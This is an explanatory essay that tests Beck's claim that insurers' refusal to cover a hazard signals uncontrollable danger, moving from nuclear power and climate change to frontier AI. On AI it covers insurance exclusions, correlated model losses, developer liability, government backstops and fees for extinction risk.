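An insurer that lacks $200 billion can try to raise it from others. Bougen (2003), in *Catastrophe risk*, examined early attempts by reinsurers and capital markets to finance catastrophes. Some used catastrophe bonds, which Eberl and Jus wanted reactor operators to issue. Bougen places these attempts between the fear that catastrophes are becoming uninsurable and "the extremes of capitalist ingenuity", and asks whether the schemes can last.

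The bonds help mainly with the size of the loss. Investors worldwide hold far more money than insurers, and many like an asset whose returns do not move with the stock market. If 2,000 funds each put $100 million into the invented plant's bonds, they could cover the whole $200 billion. The funds would still need to agree on the odds of a loss. For hurricanes, investors use catastrophe models, which are computer simulations of many possible storms and the damage each would do to the insured buildings.

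Climate change is hard to capture in these models because past storms are a poor guide to storms in a warming world. Beck counted climate change among the uninsurable risks. In *Insuring climate change?*, the geographer Johnson (2011) set out to test this "uninsurability hypothesis" on hurricane insurance in the North Atlantic. Johnson conducted more than forty long interviews with people in universities, regulatory bodies and companies, and observed thirteen conferences.

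Johnson found that most insurers and reinsurers did not include climate change in their everyday pricing. Many said they could raise prices or change policies at the annual renewal if the weather got worse. Some firms could gain from fear of climate change by excluding a danger from a general policy and selling separate cover for it. Investors in catastrophe bonds were selectively seeking profits from risky places, which seems unlike a retreat by insurers from places they could no longer cover.

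This evidence is also limited because policies renew annually, so an insurer that covers a house in Florida this year hasn't committed to covering it in 2060. After the hurricanes of 2004 and 2005, insurers raised prices sharply and cancelled policies along the southern and Gulf coasts, and hundreds of thousands of homeowners ended up with state-run insurers of last resort. The companies managed their own risk fairly well, but homeowners still faced the risk to their houses and had to pay more or change insurers.

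Even so, insurers can pay large sums. In 2017, disasters caused $337 billion in economic losses, of which insurers covered a record $144 billion, according to Swiss Re figures cited by Collier and colleagues. The loss from the invented plant would be about 40% larger than that year's insured total. Collier and colleagues argue that the debate over Beck has focused too much on whether private insurers can calculate catastrophes, because nearly all catastrophe insurance also involves the state as regulator, reinsurer or customer.

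Johnson's evidence counts against the claim that insurers cannot handle weather losses made worse by warming, such as storm damage to a roof, but it has little bearing on the irreversible losses from climate change. Beck's claim that some harms are beyond compensation concerns irreversible losses, such as a drowned coastline that no policy can restore.

### Beck's reply

Beck had already conceded in 2002 that private insurers would still have a role in covering terrorism, and he wrote that the new question was how companies, insurers and states would divide the costs. He answered his critics more fully in *World at Risk* (2009), in a chapter called "The Insurance Principle: Criticism and Counter-Criticism".

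According to Collier and colleagues, Beck now accepted that private insurance can extend to catastrophes, but he expected such cover to be "selective" and "fragile", and to grow, collapse and need government rescue. He called on social scientists to study the "simultaneous collapse and expansion of private insurance coverage". His example was terrorism insurance, which in this account private insurers offered only after the state had created a backstop. But the New Orleans airport had offers of terrorism cover more than a year before the act creating the backstop passed, which weakens the example. The backstop did make such cover cheaper and easier to find.

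The revised claim fits much of the record. Private insurers cover a small first layer of nuclear liability and leave the rest to others, and they have largely avoided covering nuclear or biological terrorism. Ericson and Doyle, who set out to challenge Beck, also use the word "fragility".

Beck's revised claim no longer supports the insurance principle, however. If cover can collapse in September and return in October while the hazard stays the same, whether insurers offer cover on a given day cannot show whether the hazard is beyond control. The revised claim may also fit any outcome, because Beck can take a refusal as evidence that the hazard is uninsurable and a policy as evidence that cover is selective and fragile. To make the claim testable, he would have to say how long private cover must last, and with how little state help, before it counts against him.

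Insurance is unstable for natural risks as well as manufactured ones. In Johnson's account, the reinsurance market for natural catastrophes depends on recurring disasters to keep prices up. Cover for hurricanes and earthquakes, which people insured against long before anyone spoke of a risk society, shrinks after a bad year and returns at a higher price.

A refusal is worth taking seriously if many competing insurers decline for years to cover the risk at any premium and have nothing to gain from declining. Even then, it shows only that the risk is too large or too poorly understood for them, and one still has to ask which.

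### Choosing between two uninsurable dangers

Some decisions offer only options that carry an uninsurable danger. In July 2008 British prime minister Gordon Brown announced plans to speed up the building of eight new nuclear reactors, and supporters of nuclear power were presenting it as a way to save the climate. Beck (2008) objected in a *Guardian* article, *All aboard the nuclear power superjet*, that this set the incalculable dangers of nuclear power against those of climate change. Many large decisions, he wrote, are choices "between different risky alternatives", often too unlike each other to compare easily. He accused governments of hiding this by playing down the uncertainties of nuclear energy and presenting it as the safe option.

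This is a fair description of the problem, but the insurance principle doesn't help solve it. The principle separates hazards that insurers will cover from those they won't. Beck considered both nuclear power and climate change uninsurable, so the principle gives no reason to prefer one to the other. A government that rejected every uninsurable danger would have to reject both nuclear reactors and the emissions they were meant to prevent.

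Choosing between options requires estimating, at least roughly, how much harm each might do and how likely that harm is. Beck does a little of this himself in the article when he remarks that improbable accidents become more probable as the number of plants grows. If all reactors of a given type carry the same small yearly risk, eight of them carry about twice the risk of four, even if no one knows what that risk is. Comparing the eight reactors with the coal or gas they would replace is much harder, because it requires estimates of both accident odds and climate damage.

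## Can insurers' behaviour tell us how dangerous frontier AI is?

Beck died in 2015, before anyone had built frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models. He extended his argument from reactors and chemicals to newer technologies, notably genetics. In his 2006 lecture he listed irreversible interventions in human genetics among the harms that it would be "too late" to compensate, but he cited no insurer in support. In 2009 he treated the human genome as the start of a "bio-world risk society".

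Using the insurance principle to judge AI therefore extends Beck's argument to a case he never considered. The extension is tempting because AI is a manufactured risk and insurers have begun to exclude it from coverage.

### Excluded, covered and silent

Many American business policies use standard wording from the Insurance Services Office. Its wording for excluding generative AI from general liability policies took effect on 1 January 2026. More than 60 insurance groups have since filed to adopt AI exclusions, according to Allen (2026), *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. State regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests.

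The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed some of the broadest wording, which would remove cover for claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. A business could lose cover for a claim because the person suing it alleges that AI was used, even if AI had nothing to do with the harm. But insurers can file an exclusion without using it. AIG obtained the option and says it has no current plans to apply it.

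In 2025 the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, published a chart that compares 14 kinds of AI loss with eight types of corporate policy. It marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. A business needs only one policy that covers each kind of loss, so this high count doesn't mean that most kinds of loss are uninsurable. An employment policy, for example, isn't expected to pay for a data breach. Injuries, data breaches and discriminatory hiring all remained insurable under at least one type of policy.

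A small group of insurers sells cover specifically for AI. Since 2018 Munich Re has sold policies that pay out if a model's accuracy falls below an agreed level. Armilla offers up to $25 million per customer for losses such as those from false chatbot answers, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers up to $50 million. Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They concluded that insurers are covering some types of AI risk and excluding others, more than the market as a whole is growing or shrinking. They relied on insurers' public statements rather than signed contracts, so they regard their count of covered threats as an upper bound.

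Most policies neither cover nor exclude AI expressly. Such a policy is called "silent" if it was written without AI in mind. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) report in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that most of insurers' exposure to AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human oversight, comes from silent policies. Allen, citing the same report, puts the share at more than 90%. Rosanes (2026) reports in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* that silent wording could lead to disputes over claims.

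Insurers are covering a great deal of AI risk without having examined it, much as they covered asbestos, so the existence of cover is not evidence that they think AI is safe.

Cover also depends on government policy. In March 2026 four Chinese ministries and agencies issued guidelines that name AI as a priority for specialized insurance, and a state-controlled insurer already covers some claims over AI-generated content. American regulators were approving exclusions at the same time. The difference in cover reflects what each government wants from its insurers more than how dangerous each country's models are.

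### Lawsuits and catastrophes

Insurers have so far seen mostly ordinary losses from AI. Air Canada had to pay a customer 812 Canadian dollars after its chatbot gave wrong advice. The engineering firm Arup lost $25 million to fraudsters who used AI to impersonate its executives. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, and its insurance did not cover the full amount (Sellers 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*).

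The largest of these losses is more than a million times the smallest, which makes it hard to say what a typical claim costs. The cumulative number of American lawsuits over generative AI also grew almost elevenfold between 2021 and 2025, according to figures Allen cites. An insurer could exclude AI for these reasons even if it was certain that no model would ever kill anyone.

Most exclusions therefore provide very little evidence about catastrophic risk. An insurer that refuses to cover losses from a chatbot's bad legal advice has not formed a view on whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon.

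Ordinary losses show who ends up paying. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. Other developers offer similar terms, although they often protect customers against copyright claims. Suppose a clinic pays $20,000 a year for a model that gives a patient dangerous advice, and a court orders the clinic to pay the patient $2 million. Under those terms, the clinic could recover at most $20,000 from the developer. If its own insurer excludes AI, the clinic must pay the remaining $1.98 million, and if it goes bankrupt, the patient bears the loss. This resembles Beck's organized irresponsibility, except that the contracts here state explicitly who will not pay.

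### One faulty model, many claims

Insurers have more reason to worry about AI causing correlated losses, which hit many policyholders at once through a shared cause, than about any single lawsuit.

Suppose 10,000 businesses each buy $1 million of cover, and each has a 1% chance of a total loss in a given year. The insurer expects 100 claims, or $100 million. If the losses are independent, the number of claims will typically be within about ten of 100, so reserves of a few tens of millions of dollars beyond the expected $100 million would cover nearly every bad year.

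Now suppose all 10,000 businesses use the same AI model, and the losses happen only if the model has a serious defect, which again has a 1% chance each year. The expected cost is still $100 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. Selling more policies to users of the same model increases the payout in the bad year.

Spreading the policies over several models would help, but there are few to choose from. Trout and colleagues report that three developers' models account for over 80% of deployments. If the 10,000 businesses were split evenly among three models that failed independently, one failure would still cost about $3.3 billion. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon described the danger as "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk". Leung and colleagues consider this danger the only genuinely new problem in insuring AI.

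Correlated losses can make a fairly harmless technology uninsurable. If a faulty model made 10,000 companies send out wrong invoices on the same day, insurers could face enormous losses even though nobody was hurt. Correlation is the most serious reason insurers give for holding back, and it concerns the risk to their own balance sheets.

### Anthropic's warning to investors

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed a prospectus for its planned public share sale. EconoTimes reports in *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) that the company warned that a single insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a severe AI incident. Zeballos-Roig (2026) reports in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* that the company also disclosed that its current policies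 "may not provide sufficient coverage".

"Capacity or expertise" covers both reasons for refusal that Beck ran together, the size of a loss and ignorance about it.

The warning comes from a customer, though, and it describes what insurers might be unable to do. A company selling shares also has a legal reason to list every danger it can think of, because investors may sue over risks it left out. But warnings can put investors off, and Anthropic went further than most companies. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the company as saying that people inside and outside it have raised concerns about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

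The head of cyber insurance at Liberty called Anthropic's IPO warning about catastrophic AI risk "a signal" (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO warning on AI catastrophe risk is “a signal”*). In Beck's argument, insurers alert the public to a danger that the technology's builders deny. Here the insurance executive was responding to a warning that the builder itself had issued.

The amounts below show how far current cover falls short. The nuclear figure comes from the Congressional Research Service, the last from Trout and colleagues, and the others from Allen.

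| Amount | What it is |
| --- | --- |
| $25–50 million | The most that specialist AI insurers offer one customer |
| About $300 million | OpenAI's reported cover for emerging AI risks in 2025 |
| $500 million | Private insurance for one American nuclear site |
| $1.5 billion | Anthropic's copyright settlement |
| Low tens of billions | A proposed pool paid for by the AI industry |
| About $100 billion | Direct damage in a hypothetical AI catastrophe |

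These limits are not a reliable way to rank the dangers. Insurers offer more cover for a reactor site than OpenAI reportedly obtained, but they have had nearly 70 years to organize nuclear pools, and lawmakers require operators to buy the cover.

### A warning about the technology

On Beck's reading, the lack of insurance cover for AI is a warning about the technology itself. In a Geneva Association survey, more than 90% of corporate insurance buyers said they needed cover for AI threats, and more than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. Insurers would like to sell more of this cover, so they presumably have a serious reason for turning these customers away.

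Part of the reason is the lack of historical data, which an article in AI Frontiers calls the core challenge of insuring AI. Even data from a few years ago may not help much, because the models change so quickly. Trout and colleagues say that the length of the tasks agents can complete doubles roughly every four months. If that pace held for two years, agents could complete tasks 64 times as long as they could when an insurer's two-year-old claims were made. Trout and colleagues also say that reliability is improving more slowly than capability.

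But some of this ignorance is limited to the insurers. Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model in April 2026 because of the model's hacking ability, and the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded that such restrictions leave insurers unable to evaluate frontier models. Anthropic knows considerably more about Mythos than insurers do. Beck's argument applies only if the hazard is incalculable in principle, and an insurer that has not been allowed to test a model cannot show that it is.

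Policy limits cause a deeper difficulty, because the core premium doesn't reflect losses above the limit. Suppose two technologies each have a one-in-1,000 yearly chance of a serious accident, which would cost $50 million with the first and $5 trillion with the second. A policy that pays at most $50 million would pay the same amount for either accident, so the core premium is $50,000 for both, although the second technology does 100,000 times as much expected harm.

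An insurer would care how much larger an accident was if the larger one also triggered thousands of its other policies. But it cannot lose more than it owns, so it has no financial reason to distinguish a disaster that would bankrupt it from one that would end civilization. The gravest dangers of frontier AI are large enough to bankrupt an insurer.

### A gap in the market

Others see the lack of cover as a problem to solve with liability law, compulsory insurance and government backstops. Cristian Trout made an early case for this in 2024, using nuclear power as the model. Trout proposed that frontier developers be liable for catastrophic accidents, up to a cap, without proof of fault. They alone would be liable, so that victims would know whom to sue, and they would have to insure this liability. Trout expected insurers to respond by modelling the risks, monitoring developers and lobbying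 for stricter regulation.

A blog post from the Institute for Law & AI, written by an employee of an AI insurer, explains why insurers might help their customers prevent accidents. When risk is lower, an insurer can charge lower premiums and attract more customers, and once it has sold a policy, it gains from every accident it helps to prevent. Car insurers, for example, offer safety training and install devices that monitor driving.

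Insurers can improve safety most where other pressures are weak. Customers can abandon a chatbot that gives bad answers, but bystanders harmed by an AI-assisted cyberattack have no business to withdraw. A developer also has little financial reason to prevent losses larger than its assets, and it may neglect unlikely disasters while racing its competitors. Compulsory insurance for catastrophic harm to bystanders would therefore improve safety more than insurance against ordinary product complaints.

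Insurers might not use this influence. Allen cites a 2025 study of cyber insurance by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who found that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover and did little to enforce security. One remedy is a specialized mutual, an insurer owned by the companies it insures. It would have the expertise to inspect frontier developers, and fewer rivals would be willing to insure them without an inspection.

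Trout's 2024 proposal has since grown into a much larger plan. In July 2026 Trout and colleagues argued that businesses using AI agents could buy cover worth billions of dollars by 2030 if insurers shared data and standards. They thought societal-scale harms, such as biological attacks, the collapse of critical infrastructure or humans losing control of AI, would require new institutions, possibly including a developers' mutual, catastrophe bonds and government backstops.

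Allen sketches a layered scheme with about $500 million of private cover, then an industry-funded pool in the low tens of billions of dollars, with the government covering losses above that. The pool's size is a proposal for what the AI industry should pay, so it does not show that private insurers could bear such losses today. If five developers shared a $20 billion pool, each would owe $4 billion after a disaster, compared with about $158 million per reactor in the American nuclear scheme. The developer that caused the disaster might be unable to pay its share.

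Trout works for AIUC, which sells AI insurance, and the co-authors include employees of insurers, the broker Aon, Anthropic and OpenAI. An AI insurer gains if people believe that ordinary AI losses are insurable and that the state should cover the largest ones, which is roughly what the report concludes. That doesn't make the report wrong, and its warning that AI is becoming harder to insure is unlikely to help AIUC sell insurance.

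Allen's paper for CSIS, published in September 2026, makes four proposals:

- a national database of AI incidents, with voluntary reports of routine failures and compulsory reports of severe ones
- a working group of federal and state officials to review how broad AI exclusions should be
- a federal backstop for catastrophic AI losses, placed above private and industry money
- licensed independent organizations that verify the safety of AI systems

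The nonprofit Fathom, which developed the fourth idea, paid for the research. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) objects that letting developers pick their own auditors creates a conflict of interest. Weil would require liability insurance instead, so that whoever assesses the risk stands to lose money on it. Allen replies that the verifiers would need a public licence and that insurers could use their findings.

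Allen also sees a limit to the nuclear comparison. Reactors are in known locations, and an accident at one is easy to identify. A faulty model could cause harm through thousands of businesses at once, so lawmakers would have to define in advance which losses count as one AI catastrophe.

Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, both experts on insurance law, doubt that the gap will last. They argued in May 2026 that fears about AI's insurability would prove exaggerated or unwarranted, since existing policies already pay some claims and a specialist market is forming. Allen answers that a government backstop would then cost nothing, because no loss would trigger it. But a promise to pay for catastrophes can make developers and insurers less careful even if the government never pays.

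The two readings also differ on what a backstop would achieve. Allen wants more insurance partly because missing cover slows the adoption of AI. If the government promised to pay for the worst losses and insurers returned to the market, AI would spread faster, but the models would be no safer unless insurers demanded safeguards. Someone who agreed with Beck could fairly complain that the state had removed the warning provided by insurers' refusal to cover AI.

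### If nobody is left to pay

Human extinction is the hardest case for both readings. An insurer could sell extinction cover at a profit for as long as anyone was willing to buy it, because nobody would be left to make a claim if humanity died out. The expected payout is zero whether the yearly chance of extinction is one in a billion or one in ten.

Nobody sensible would buy insurance against everyone dying, so that risk stays uninsured for lack of customers. Insurers have no need to refuse it, so the insurance principle, which treats their refusal as a sign of danger, fails to identify it. A technology that could only work perfectly or kill everyone would look cheap to insure.

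Beck's idea of non-compensatibility fits this case far better. Extinction is the clearest example of a harm that no one could be compensated for, whatever insurers do. The idea also supports his concern with preventing such harms rather than paying for them, but it gives no estimate of how likely extinction is.

The other reading has a problem because liability law works by making companies pay after harm occurs. Even unlimited liability gives a developer no extra reason to be careful if it expects no survivors to sue, and a government backstop is worthless if there is no government. Compulsory insurance can still help indirectly. An insurer that demands better security to prevent a $10 billion cyberattack may also make it harder to steal a model that could do far worse. But the insurer would demand only precautions that pay for themselves by preventing survivable losses.

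One way around this is to charge developers before the harm occurs. In 2024 Trout also proposed that governments require frontier developers to pay fees for the risks that no private insurer can cover, with the fees based on surveys of experts, including the developers themselves. Gabriel Weil suggested the same year that courts could award extra damages after smaller accidents that might easily have become uninsurable disasters, though this requires a smaller accident to happen first.

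The fee doesn't depend on anyone surviving to claim compensation, but setting it requires an estimate of the probability of extinction. Suppose a government values each of eight billion lives at $1 million and ignores future generations. If a developer adds a one-in-a-million yearly chance of extinction, the fee is $8 billion a year, about half of Anthropic's reported revenue for the first six months of 2026. If the chance is one in 1,000, the fee is $8 trillion a year, which no company could pay, so it would amount to a ban. The government cannot learn from insurance markets which of these probabilities is closer to the truth.
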